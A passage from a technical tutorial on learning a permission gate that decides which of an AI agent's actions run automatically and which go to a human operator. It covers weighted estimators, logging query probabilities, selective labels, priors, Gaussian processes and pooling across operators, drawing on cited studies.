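In a week with no objections from the low band, the estimate also looks more precise than it is. The usual variance estimate uses only the objections found, so it gives a standard deviation of about 19 instead of 35. But 90 checks without an objection are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a low-band objection rate of up to 3.3%, or about 300 objectionable actions.

Weighting also magnifies mistaken rejections, which already outnumber real objections in the low band if the operator makes a mistake 1% of the time. The 90 checks produce about 0.9 mistaken rejections a week, and each counts as 100, so they add about 90 false objections a week on average. The gate should have the operator confirm every low-band rejection before it enters the estimate, which adds only about one question a week.

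### Clipping and normalising

Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 20, a low-band objection adds 20 instead of 100, and the standard deviation falls from 35 to 19. But the estimate averages 68 instead of 75, because the nine low-band objections count as fewer than two. More data doesn't remove this bias, so in the running example the unclipped average becomes more accurate than the clipped one after about 17 weeks. Clipping also underweights the false allows, which the operator most needs to know about.

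Dropping the labels with the largest weights is even worse. Kang and Schafer advise against it because those labels come from the cases most like the unlabelled ones, so they are the best evidence about the unlabelled cases.

Normalising means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. It matters when the number of checks varies by chance. Suppose the lottery picks 110 low-band actions instead of 90 and the operator approves them all. Without normalising, the estimate is 11,000 acceptable actions in a band that has only 9,000. Normalising keeps every rate between 0 and 100%, with a small bias that shrinks as labels accumulate. Normalising barely improves the estimate of 75 objections, because the error there comes from a few rare events and not from the number of checks.

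The two remedies work badly together. Capping the weights at 20 makes the 90 low-band labels stand for 1,800 actions instead of 9,000. The sum of weights falls to 2,800, and dividing the example's 70 objections by that sum gives an objection rate of 2.5%, more than three times the true rate.

*Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (Saco, 2026) recommends limiting the probabilities before the random draw instead of trimming the weights afterwards. In the running example, checking 5% of the low band would also limit the weight to 20. This would reduce the standard deviation to about 22 without any bias, but it would take 450 low-band questions a week instead of 90. How best to spread a fixed number of questions over the bands is a separate problem.

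### Adding a model: the doubly robust estimator

Weighting ignores everything the learner already believes about the unlabelled actions. The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions for all the actions and uses the weighted labels to correct them. If $m_i$ is the model's objection probability for action $i$, then

$$\hat R_{\text{dr}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\, m_i + \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right]$$

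The second term is the model's error on each labelled action, counted as many times as that action stands for others.

To see why the estimator survives one mistake, suppose the true query probability is $\pi^*$ but the log has $\pi$, and the true objection probability is $p$ but the model predicts $m$. The expected value of the bracket is $m + (\pi^*/\pi)(p-m)$. Subtracting $p$ leaves the average error:

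$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\right)(m - p)$$

This is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. If the model is correct, the labelled errors average to zero whatever the weights are, and if the query probabilities are correct, the correction term removes the model's bias exactly. The middle band shows both cases, as well as the case where neither is correct. Its true values are 36 objections, an objection rate of 4% and a query probability of 10%.

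| Model predicts | Query probability used | Model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (right) | 20% (wrong) | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| 2% (wrong) | 10% (right) | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| 2% (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 18 | 18 | 27 |

In the last row the combination still beats either method alone, but that isn't guaranteed. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with a true mean of 210 and estimated the mean using two plausible but wrong models. With samples of 1,000, the root-mean-square error was 1.7 for the regression model alone, 12 for weighting alone and 157 for the doubly robust estimator. Most of that last error came from a few enormous weights multiplying the regression model's mistakes.

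This result is less worrying for a gate than for a medical survey, because the gate sets its own query probabilities and doesn't have to estimate them. Saco shows that the estimate stays valid even with a poor model if the experiment records the probabilities it used. One condition is that the model scoring each case was fitted only to earlier cases, so a gate should score each week's actions with a model fitted to previous weeks.

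When the probabilities are known, the model is used to reduce variance, and the score helps little. If it predicts a 0.1% chance of objection for every low-band action, the prediction error when an objection occurs is almost as large as before. A predictor that gave the nine objectionable actions a 50% chance and the rest almost none would cut the standard deviation from 35 to about 23. The score can't do this, or those nine actions wouldn't be in the low band. The gain has to come from a separate predictor with information that the score lacks.

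Weighting also matters less for fitting the score than for estimating a rate. Sportisse and colleagues explain that when labels are missing at random and the model has the right form, fitting it to the labelled actions alone gives the right feature weights on average. But a sum of three features never has exactly the right form, so an unweighted fit will match the high band, where most labels are, and may be far off in the low band, even though most actions fall there.

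### The overlap condition

Every method so far requires the query probability to be above zero for every kind of action, a condition called overlap or positivity. If the gate never queries the operator about the low band, there are no labels from that band to weight. The middle and high bands contain 66 objectionable actions, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.66% (if the low band has none) to 90.66% (if the operator would reject everything in it). Assuming that the low band is no worse than the middle band narrows the range to between 0.66% and 4.26%. That assumption may be sensible, but it relies on the score that the learner is trying to correct.

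Overlap has to hold for each combination of features, not just for each band. A standing "always allow" rule for shell commands sets their query probability to zero, as does a fixed tier that allows all file reads before the gate computes a score. Random checks should run before these rules, because checks that run afterward never reach those actions. Otherwise, the estimate should exclude those actions and be labelled accordingly.

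Making the thresholds fuzzy doesn't help either. A gate that asks more often about actions closer to the threshold produces labels near it, but *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* points out that adding randomness to a soft rule has no effect on candidates that a hard cut-off has already excluded. The paper's remedy is a minimum probability that applies to all candidates.

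In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that overlap rarely holds when experts decide who gets a label, because the cases that experts find easy never get one. They worked with 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if staff investigate. They treat the staff's decision as the label wherever staff almost always decide the same way, and weight the remaining cases as usual. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on cases that staff would confidently dismiss, and testing it on investigated cases didn't reveal the problem.

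A gate can use this approach when the consistent decisions are the operator's own, as with a narrow allow rule. The gate's automatic approvals don't count, because 9,000 identical decisions based on the same score aren't independent evidence. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) warns that even human consistency may reflect a shared mistake. The data alone can't show whether it does.

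### What to log

None of these corrections works if the log lacks the query probability, and reconstructing it months later is usually hopeless. The gate should write the following when it makes the decision:

- **The query probability actually used**, after every cap and override. If two independent lotteries can trigger a question, with chances of 1% and 5%, the figure to record is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%.
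- **The gate version**, including weights, thresholds and standing rules. The same action may have a query probability of 1% in March and 100% in April, and each label needs the figure from its own week.
- **The features as they were at the time**, stored as values. "Recipient is a known customer" may be false when the agent sends an email and true a week later.
- **The reason for asking**, such as a score in the ask band, a random check, a fixed rule, a planted test or a request from the agent. Unsolicited complaints need their own code, because they have no query probability.

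The operator's answer joins this record later, under the same event number.

These precautions come from experience with other systems. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a service built at Microsoft that learned which news stories to show on the MSN homepage. The paper reports that some features were stored as references to database entries that another process later changed. When editors locked a story in place, typical systems recorded the editors' choice but logged the probability of the story that the algorithm had picked. Sometimes the probability was accidentally included among the features, where a learner can mistake it for a property of the case. In a gate, the learner could then predict objections from the gate's own probability of asking about an action.

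Their service also waits a fixed time for feedback before it uses any record, so that quick responses don't count for more than slow ones. A gate should do the same, because an operator may take longer to approve actions than to reject them. But the service also fills in missing feedback with a default value such as zero, which a gate should avoid because it would record every unanswered prompt in an approval log as an approval.

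Saco suggests grouping the actions by logged probability and comparing that probability with the share of each group the system selected. Among 9,000 actions logged at 1%, the gate should have asked about 90, give or take 20. If it asked about 45, something between the lottery and the operator is dropping questions. This simple check catches the worst bugs, but passing it doesn't prove that the log is right.

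### When the reason for asking isn't in the log

Questions often have causes that the features don't capture. An agent may stop to ask because of something it read in a document, or a colleague may tell the operator to watch a certain job. This kind of selection can reverse the learned weights as well as add noise.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 file edits that look harmless, but ten of them would expose a password. The agent notices eight of the ten and asks about them, and it also asks about 20 harmless ones for no particular reason. The operator rejects only the eight, so the log shows an objection rate of 29% for edits, although the true rate is 1%. The gate also asks about every file deletion, and the operator rejects 5% of those. A learner will rate edits as far more objectionable than deletions and may give irreversibility a negative weight.

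Weighting by the recorded features doesn't help because the log doesn't record whether an edit exposes a password. In the log, 2.8% of edits led to a question, so every label gets the same weight, about 36, and the estimated objection rate stays at 29%. Weighting by the true probabilities of a question, 80% for edits that expose a password and 2% for the rest, would give about ten objections per 1,000 edits.

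In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found such a reversal in medicine. They trained three models on heart traces only from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test, to predict which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. A model's score is how often it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients, but 0.38 to 0.48 for serious heart events among untested patients, which is worse than guessing.

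The outcomes differed between the two groups, so the hospital data can't isolate the cause, but a simulation in the same study can. Training on tested patients gave 0.378, both without correction and with weights based on the recorded input. Weights based on the true selection probabilities, which depend partly on information the model never saw, gave 0.638.

One remedy is to record the hidden reason by having the agent choose a code for why it is asking. "Possible secret in file" then becomes a feature like any other. A more dependable remedy is to select actions at random for checking before anything else happens, and to mark all of them, including those the gate or the agent would have asked about anyway. As long as the operator answers them, these actions are a fair sample regardless of what prompts other questions. Without such a sample, the log can only narrow the answer to a range.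 *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact error rates only if labels are missing at random given the recorded features and the chance of a label stays clearly above zero.

### Several reviewers with different habits

Random checks can't reveal what a refused action would have done. Some deployments can get evidence about this from differences between reviewers. When several people share the queue of prompts and some approve more than others, an action that one reviewer refuses might have been approved by another. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) works out what these differences can establish when prompts are assigned to reviewers at random.

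Reviewer A approves 90% of prompts, and 3% of all A's prompts end in visible harm. The share of proposed actions that would do harm if they ran is therefore at least 3%, and at most 13% if every action A refused would also have done harm. Reviewer B approves 95% of prompts, and 1% of all B's prompts end in harm, which gives a range of 1% to 6%. Both reviewers get the same mix of actions, so the true share must be in both ranges, between 3% and 6%. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can narrow such a range without further assumptions.

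A stronger condition allows an exact figure. Roughly, nothing that the reviewers notice but the log omits can affect both the risk of harm and the gap between their decisions. With two reviewers, the figure is then the difference in visible harm divided by the difference in approvals. For A and B that is (1% − 3%) / (95% − 90%), or −40%, which is impossible. B approves more actions but lets through less harm, so B is probably better at spotting bad actions as well as more lenient.

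Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with ten simulated loan officers. Classifiers trained to do well in the worst case within the range were more accurate than those trained on the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held, probably because a ratio of two small differences is hard to estimate. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as no correction, which agrees with the simulation by Schubert and colleagues.

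The method assumes that the right answer is the same whoever reviews the action. This assumption is reasonable for harm, since a deleted database is gone whoever approved the deletion. It is doubtful for approval labels, because two colleagues can carefully review the same refund and disagree. In that case, splitting prompts between them at random measures how much their preferences differ, and the organisation has to decide whose answer the gate should learn.

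## Fitting the weights from a handful of labels

The risk score has four numbers to learn, a starting level $b$ and three weights, and the gate compares the score with two thresholds. Approvals and rejections can't determine all six. For example, the gate with $b = -7$, weights of 3, 2 and 3, and thresholds of −4.6 and 0.4 blocked a large payment to a new supplier. Doubling all six numbers raises the payment's score from 1 to 2 and the upper threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, so the gate still blocks it, and every other decision stays the same too. Adding 5 to $b$ and to both thresholds also leaves every decision unchanged.

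The learner therefore has to fix the scale of either the score or the thresholds before it fits the other. The logistic function fixes the scale of the score, because one extra point always multiplies the odds of an objection by about 2.7. If the operator rejects 20% of one kind of action and 80% of another, their scores must be 2.8 apart. The learner can fit $b$ and the weights on this scale, and the thresholds can be set later, once someone has decided how bad each kind of mistake is.

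Some weights stay undetermined no matter how many labels the operator gives. Suppose every action in the log is either both irreversible and external, like sending an email, or neither. The labels can then determine only the sum $w_1 + w_2$. Weights of 3 and 1 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 3 for all of these actions. The predictions can differ only when the agent proposes an action with just one of the two features, such as deleting a local file.

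### Logistic regression with a prior

Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. This often fails with few labels. Suppose the operator answers 50 questions and rejects three actions, all of them external. Lowering the predicted risk of internal actions always improves the fit a little, so the weight on external reach grows without limit. The gate would then treat internal actions as perfectly safe based on only three rejections.

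A prior prevents this. It describes what the learner believes about each number before it sees any labels, usually as a bell curve around a starting value. A weight with a prior mean of 2 and a variance of 1 lies between about 0 and 4 with 95% probability, so the feature multiplies the odds of an objection by something between 1 and 50. Let $\theta_j$ stand for $b$ and the weights, $\mu_j$ for their starting values and $\sigma_j^2$ for their prior variances. The learner then minimises

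$$-\sum_i \left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right] + \sum_j \frac{(\theta_j - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval. The first sum grows when the predictions fit the answers badly, and the second grows when the numbers move away from their starting values.

A single update shows how this works. Start with $b = -4$, three weights of 2 and a prior variance of 1 for each number. The operator rejects an email to a customer, with features 1, 1, 0. Its score was −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the predicted objection probability was 50%. Newton's method, a standard way to minimise such a sum, divides the slope by the curvature. For one label and prior variances of 1, it gives

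$$\Delta = \frac{y - p}{1 + p(1-p)(1 + x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2)} = \frac{0.5}{1 + 0.25 \times 3} = 0.286$$

Each weight changes by $\Delta$ times its feature, and $b$ changes by $\Delta$. So $b$ rises to −3.714, the first two weights rise to 2.286, and the weight on money stays at 2. Further steps would bring the change to 0.293, so one step is nearly enough.

| Proposed action | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Objection probability before | After |
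|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | 0, 0, 0 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Delete a local file that has no backup | 1, 0, 0 | 12% | 19% |
| Move a large sum between own accounts | 0, 0, 1 | 12% | 15% |
| Email a customer | 1, 1, 0 | 50% | 70% |

The estimated probability that the operator would object to a deletion rises by more than half, even though the operator has given no answer about deletions. The rejection doesn't show which feature of the email caused it, so the learner adjusts the weights of all the email's features equally. Sharing weights across actions lets a handful of labels cover many kinds of action, but it also spreads errors. If the lower threshold were 2%, one rejected email would make the gate send every file edit to the operator for approval.

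A tighter prior on the starting level $b$ mostly avoids that. With a variance of 0.1 for $b$ and 1 for the weights, the same rejection moves the email to 67% and the file edit only from 1.8% to 1.9%. A tight prior is usually sensible because random checks and other deployments provide better evidence about $b$ than one surprising answer.

Surprising answers change the fit most. With the original prior, an approved file edit lowers $b$ by 0.02, while a rejected one raises it by almost 1 and lifts the objection probability of all such edits to about 4.5%. Because a rejection with this much influence may be a mistake, the learner can allow for label errors by replacing $p$ in the first sum with $q$, the probability of a recorded rejection. If the operator mistakenly approves half of the objectionable actions and rejects 1% of the acceptable ones, a rejected file edit has about half as much influence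 with this change.

With unscaled selection weights, a low-band label that stands for 100 actions would count as 100 separate answers when weighed against the prior, and one rejected file edit would push the objection probability of file edits to 93%. The weekly sample of 280 labels, with weights of 100, 10 and 1, carries about as much information as 110 equally weighted labels, so the weights should be scaled to sum to 110 instead of 10,000. But each high-band answer then counts as only a hundredth of a label, although the high band supplied 30 of the 34 rejections. With so few labels, it is often better to fit without weights and use the weighted objection rate to check $b$.

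Even a good fitting method needs many labels to estimate the weights precisely. In the deployment with 10,000 actions a week, the operator would reject 6.6% of the actions in the top two bands. If the operator answers questions about 50 random actions from those bands in the first week, and a third of the actions are irreversible, the 95% range for the weight on irreversibility narrows from about ±2 to ±1.4 at best. The prior still contributes about half of the information about that weight.

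### Where the prior comes from

A new kind of deployment has no past answers from which to set the prior means. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, get them from a language model. They ask the model for trade-offs in familiar units, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, because weights have no natural units. They then convert the answers into weights.

The tests covered seven datasets of choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards. Before seeing any of a person's own choices, the language model's prior predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior centred on zero. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, it was as useful as data from 6 to 40 earlier users. Measured by accuracy, it was as useful as data from at most about six users on all but one dataset. So it helps in the first few deployments, and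 data from real operators soon replaces it. On most of the datasets, removing the description of the person made little difference, so a language model would probably produce similar priors for very different operators.

The researchers also asked the language model how uncertain it was, but they had to widen its ranges about 16-fold before the learner could learn from new choices. They eventually used one fixed variance for every weight instead. None of the datasets involved approving an agent's actions, but overconfident priors are probably a risk there too.

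The operator can be asked the same kind of question: "How large a payment would worry you as much as deleting a file with no backup?" If the answer is 40% of the ceiling, then $w_1$ is 0.4 times $w_3$. One answer gives a ratio that might take weeks of approvals to estimate. Because the question is hypothetical, the prior should be centred on that ratio but wide enough for the labels to correct it.

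### A gate that learns from similar actions

A weighted sum gives the same score to any two actions with the same values for the three features. An operator may accept deletions in a temporary folder and object to them everywhere else, and no set of three weights can represent that preference. The designer can add a feature for the folder, but only if they realize it is needed.

*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) replaces the sum with a Gaussian process, which gives every possible action its own score and assumes that similar actions have similar scores. Unlike the risk score, this score $f$ is higher when the operator is more likely to approve. The approval probability is $\Phi(f)$, where $\Phi$ is the probit curve, which is S-shaped much like the logistic curve. The probability is 50% at $f = 0$, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2.

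A function called a kernel measures how similar two actions are. Ou multiplies three similarities:

$$k = k_{\text{tool}} \times k_{\text{context}} \times k_{\text{time}}$$

The first compares the tools and their arguments, the second compares the context, such as the repository and the type of task, and the third gives older answers less weight. Because the kernel is a product, an answer carries over only if the two actions are alike in every respect. Suppose the model starts at a 50% chance of approval for everything, with a prior variance of 1, and the operator denies one action. The chance of approval for the same action falls to 33%. For an action with a tool similarity of 0.9 and a context similarity of 0.8, the kernel is 0.72 and the chance falls to 38%. If the context similarity is only 0.1, the chance falls only to 49%.

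In Ou's example, when the operator denies a database command that deletes a table, the gate also becomes less likely to allow one that empties a table. A tool with no history starts at the prior, so the gate asks the operator.

The decision rule uses the average approval probability over all the scores that are still plausible. If the score for an action has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this average is

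$$\hat p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

The gate compares $\hat p$ with two thresholds as before, but now it runs actions above the upper one and blocks those below the lower one. If the upper threshold is 95%, an action with $\mu = 2$ and no uncertainty runs, because its approval probability is 98%. With the same $\mu$ and a variance of 3, the probability is 84%, so the gate asks the operator. Logistic regression with a prior can do the same if the learner tracks the variances as well as the best estimates.

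The weighted sum is also a Gaussian process. With prior variances of 1, its kernel is 1 plus the sum of the products of matching features. In the worked update, the rejected email has a kernel value of 3 with itself and 2 with the file deletion, and their scores rose in the same ratio, by 0.857 and 0.571. A designer can add the two models' kernels, which gives the gate readable weights for most of its behaviour and a second component that learns exceptions such as the temporary folder.

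### Ou's simulation

Ou tested the gate on a stream of 1,500 simulated decisions, repeated with six random seeds. The simulation included 18 tools, eight levels of target sensitivity and seven task contexts. The first 560 decisions were for learning, the next 490 for validation and the last 450 for a test with fixed thresholds. Ou compared the gate with a learner that treated each tool separately.

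| Validation phase | Gaussian-process gate | Each tool separately |
|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 68% | 100% |
| Accuracy of automatic decisions | 97.3% | 69% |
| False-allow rate | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The false-allow rates are almost equal, so the second learner must have erred mostly by blocking acceptable actions. Ou chose the thresholds on the same validation decisions, so the 97.3% may overstate accuracy. However, accuracy in the test phase was even higher, at 99.7% on the 64% of actions that the gate decided itself.

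Ou also tested both learners on an action neither had asked about, writing a file to a test directory. The Gaussian process made the right decision 98.7% of the time by extrapolating from similar actions. The other learner averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which is possible only if it was always right in four runs and always wrong in two. Because it didn't use similarity between actions, it could rely only on how it happened to treat the tool in general.

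The operator in this study is synthetic. It approves actions with exactly the probit probabilities that the gate's model assumes, which real people won't do, though Ou made the task harder with a hidden safety veto and an abrupt change in tolerance. The gate also needed many answers. It sent most of the early decisions to the operator, and Ou counts 508 questions over the 940 later decisions, although the shares of actions in the ask band would imply only about 315. An operator who answers 50 questions a week would need more than ten weeks to supply 560 labels. The predicted probabilities were off by about 19 percentage points on average, mostly because the model was too unsure about unfamiliar actions, so a 95% threshold wouldn't mean a real approval rate of 95%. In Ou's test, the ask band was no better than random selection at choosing informative questions.

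### Borrowing from other operators

A vendor with many deployments can use the other operators' answers as the prior. Suppose that across the whole fleet of deployments, operators reject 4% of a certain kind of action, and the learner treats this rate as worth 50 observations, or 2 rejections in 50. A new operator then rejects 2 out of 10. The pooled estimate is

$$\frac{2 + 2}{50 + 10} = 6.7\%$$

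and not the 20% in the operator's own record. Two rejections in ten could easily be chance, so the estimate moves only part of the way.

The number 50 describes how much operators differ, so the learner should estimate it from the spread between established operators, after allowing for the spread that chance alone would produce. If the fleet rate is worth $m$ observations, operators' true rates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96/(m+1)}$. For $m = 50$ that is 2.7 percentage points, and about 95% of operators have a rate between 0.5% and 11%. If the fleet's records show a standard deviation of 10 points instead, $m$ is about 3 and the new operator's estimate is 16%.

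The same idea works for the weights. In a hierarchical model, each operator's weights come from a bell curve around the fleet's average weights, and the fleet's data determine both the centre and the width. These give the $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ for the logistic fit. If operators agree about irreversibility but differ about money, the fit will keep the irreversibility weight near the fleet's average and let the operator's own labels move the money weight further from it.

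### How well pooling predicts permissions

The closest test with real people concerns permission to share data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 participants to train a fictional assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport scan with a travel-booking service. They chose from four answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share.

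The researchers then combined two ways of predicting the answers. With in-context learning, they put a person's earlier answers and background into a language model's prompt and asked for the next answer. With collaborative filtering, which is also used for many shopping recommendations, they predicted a person's answers from those of people with similar records.

The combined model correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions from 181 participants. The language model alone reached 84.4% and collaborative filtering alone 83.3%, so combining them added less than a percentage point of accuracy. The combined model wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that participants refused, down from 17.9% with the language model alone. That is still about one in seven, too many for a system controlling access to passports or payments. On the 25.9% of decisions where the combined model was most confident,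 accuracy was 94.4%.

A person's own answers mattered a great deal at first:

| Earlier queries by the same person | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly granted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The first one to four queries add 10.8 points of accuracy, and the last step adds 1.4. But each query covers several pieces of data, so the first step represents roughly eight decisions per person. The participants granted 69% of the 7,563 requests, so a model that always guessed "yes" would beat the starting accuracy of 66.9%, though it would wrongly grant every request they refused.

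The main limitation of the 85.1% figure is that it measures only how well the model predicts firm preferences, because Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers. For data that the task needed, these made up about 45% of the answers. The rest came from people who wanted the assistant to ask next time, and a gate with an ask band has to handle those cases.

Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, reused the data but kept the undecided answers. They counted "always share" as granted and the other three answers as not granted, then predicted the answers of 51 people from their background alone. They measured how often a model ranks a random granted request above a random one that wasn't granted. Guessing would score 0.5. A separate logistic regression for each permission scored 0.55, and their own model,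 PATH, scored 0.68. Another neural network did as well as PATH on this measure, so the gain seems to come from learning all the permissions together rather than from PATH's design.

PATH's treatment of related permissions is still useful for a gate. It multiplies the chance of a permission by the chances of the permissions it depends on. If there is a 90% chance that an operator lets the agent read a folder, and a 50% chance that they let it edit a folder it can read, the chance that they allow editing is 45%. This way, the gate never predicts that an operator allows editing but forbids reading.

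How much pooling can help depends on how similar people are, and researchers have read the same data differently. Wu and colleagues stress that 69.7% of pairs of participants had similar preferences on at least 60% of the data types. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a study of how well language models simulate users' privacy choices, describes the preferences as highly varied between people and dependent on context. The second reading seems more useful for designing a gate. Two people who each said yes at random 69% of the time would already agree on 57% of requests. People did agree about harmless data such as fitness goals, and the model predicted their answers perfectly. But they split almost evenly on account credentials, and the model was right only 59% of the time on payment details.

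### Reasoning from precedents

Some answers follow from earlier ones without any estimate of weights. An operator who approved an €80 refund to a customer will almost certainly approve a €50 refund to the same customer for the same reason. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies this principle to data-sharing requests. A language model assigns a level to each part of a request, such as the sensitivity of the data or the user's trust in the recipient. The system then looks for earlier requests that differ from the new one in at most one part. It approves the new request if the user approved one of these that was at least as sensitive, and refuses it if the user refused one that was no more sensitive. If precedents conflict, the system follows the majority. If there are no precedents or they tie, it asks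 the user.

With GPT-5 on a survey about student data, the system had an F1 score of 84.8% for approvals, compared with 74.4% for a language model that read the past answers and could also decline to decide. (F1 is high only if most predicted approvals are right and the model finds most of the real ones.) But the system decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while the language model decided 2,961. A language model forced to answer everything scored 82.0% on those 1,603 requests, so most of the improvement came from leaving the harder requests to the user.

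That is still a good property in a gate, and the operator can check each decision against the precedent behind it. When Flemings and colleagues cut the history from 60 earlier answers to 20 in a smart-home survey, the method's score fell by 3.4 points and the language model's fell by 8.8, though the method decided fewer requests. They didn't test users with no history. Of 20 errors they examined, ten came from a wrong ordering of levels, often because a value such as "housemate" appeared only once or twice in the record. Another five came from users contradicting their own earlier answers.

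A weighted sum can use the same principle if the designer forbids negative weights. An action that is no riskier than an approved one on any feature then never gets a higher risk score. The constraint also keeps a few odd labels from producing an absurd fit, such as one in which irreversibility makes an action safer.

### A baseline from phones

Android phones had a version of this problem years earlier. From version 6, Android asked the user the first time an app requested a certain kind of data, then applied that answer to every later request of the same kind. In 2017, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues measured how well this rule works in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. They installed modified software on 131 people's phones and collected 4,224 answers about real data requests as they happened.

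The ask-on-first-use rule matched people's later answers 84.6% of the time. A model trained only on other people's answers was 66.6% accurate, close to the no-history figure in Wu's study eight years later. For the 47% of people whose answers varied with the circumstances, its accuracy was 56.2%, little better than chance. Adding up to 12 of the person's own answers raised accuracy to 96.8%.

These figures are medians across people, so they don't show that the model predicted a small group's decisions poorly. After 12 answers, it still had low confidence about at least one decision for 10 of the 131 participants, and its median accuracy for those ten was 60%. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest limiting the prompts for such people, since more questions may not help. For an agent that can pay invoices, a better response is to keep asking these people about risky actions instead of predicting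 their answers.

Any learned gate should have to beat the first-use rule, which needs no weights and no data from other operators. For actions an agent repeats all day, remembering the operator's last answer is hard to improve on. The weights and the prior are useful for new actions, where the rule has no earlier answer to reuse.

### Which model for how many labels

The number of rejections limits the model more than the number of answers does. A common rule of thumb in statistics asks for about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each number in a logistic fit without a prior. Four numbers would need 40 rejections. If the operator rejects 6.6% of the actions in the top two bands, that takes about 600 answers, or 12 weeks at 50 a week. The following boundaries are rough, and a good fleet prior shifts them all:

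| Answers from this operator | Reasonable model |
|---|---|
| None | Prior weights from the fleet or a language model, with a wide ask band |
| Up to about 20 | The same weights, with only $b$ adjusted |
| About 20 to several hundred | Logistic regression with a prior on every weight |
| Several hundred or more | The weighted sum plus a Gaussian process for exceptions |

A log of 20 answers contains about one rejection, which is enough to suggest that the operator is stricter than average but not to explain why. Precedents can help at every stage because they settle cases that nearly repeat the operator's past decisions and leave the rest to the score.

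Pooling works worst for an unusual operator. Suppose an operator's true rejection rate for a kind of action is 20%, while the fleet average is 4% and is weighted as 50 observations. The estimate is 6.7% after 10 typical answers and 12% after 50, and it takes 150 to reach 16%. If the gate runs actions automatically below 10%, it stops asking about this kind of action after 10 answers, and only random checks can then correct the estimate. The error is less serious for an operator who is more lenient than the fleet, because the gate asks some needless questions and the answers correct the estimate.

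Wu's participants included people like this. For the worst-predicted fifth, the recommendations based on similar users were right 89.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the best-predicted fifth. When those recommendations were wrong, the combined model usually followed them anyway, even though its prompt included the person's own answers.

The learner can check whether an operator's labels conflict with the fleet's data before relying on that data. If operators' rejection rates vary as the value of 50 implies, about 7% of operators would reject two or more of their first ten actions, so two rejections are weak evidence of a conflict. Only about 1 in 500 would reject four or more. After four rejections in ten, the pooled estimate is still only 10%, but the more likely explanation is that this operator doesn't resemble the fleet.

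A mixed prior handles this automatically. For example, it might put 95% of the belief on the fleet's distribution and 5% on the possibility that the operator's rate is anywhere from 0 to 100%. Two rejections in ten then give an estimate of 8%, close to the pooled figure. Four rejections in ten give 33%, because they shift most of the belief to the second possibility.

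## Using the unlabelled actions

The more than 9,000 unlabelled actions a week in the running example show how common each kind of action is and which actions resemble each other, but they can't show what the operator thinks.

Counting the actions of each kind requires no answers from the operator, and it improves the estimated rejection rate. Suppose the middle band consists of 600 file deletions and 300 emails. The operator reviews 20 of each, approves all the deletions and rejects two emails. The raw rejection rate is 2 in 40, or 5%. But deletions are twice as common as emails, so a better estimate for the band is (600 × 0% + 300 × 10%) / 900, or 3.3%.

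Unlabelled actions alone don't help estimate the weights. Fitting finds weights that make the recorded answers probable. An action without an answer could have received either one, and the model's probabilities for the two always add up to 1, so the action fits all weights equally well. Sportisse and colleagues show that this holds whenever labels are missing at random. Learning more from the 9,000 actions requires either an extra assumption or a second source of opinion.

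*Don't Fear the Unlabelled* (Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei, 2022) describes two of the usual assumptions for learning from unlabelled cases. The first is that small changes in the features don't change the answer much, and the second is that cases fall into separate clusters whose members mostly share an answer. The paper calls such assumptions strong and essentially untestable. An agent's payments, for example, might cluster around €50 subscriptions and €2,000 invoices. If the operator objects to anything above €500, the boundary between approval and rejection falls in the gap between the clusters, and the second assumption helps. If the operator instead objects to new suppliers, the boundary cuts through both clusters. The clusters reflect the agent's work, which may have little to do with the operator's objections.

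### Self-training

Self-training is the oldest way to use unlabelled data, and it relies on these assumptions. For a gate, it would work like this:

1. Fit the risk score to the actions the operator answered.
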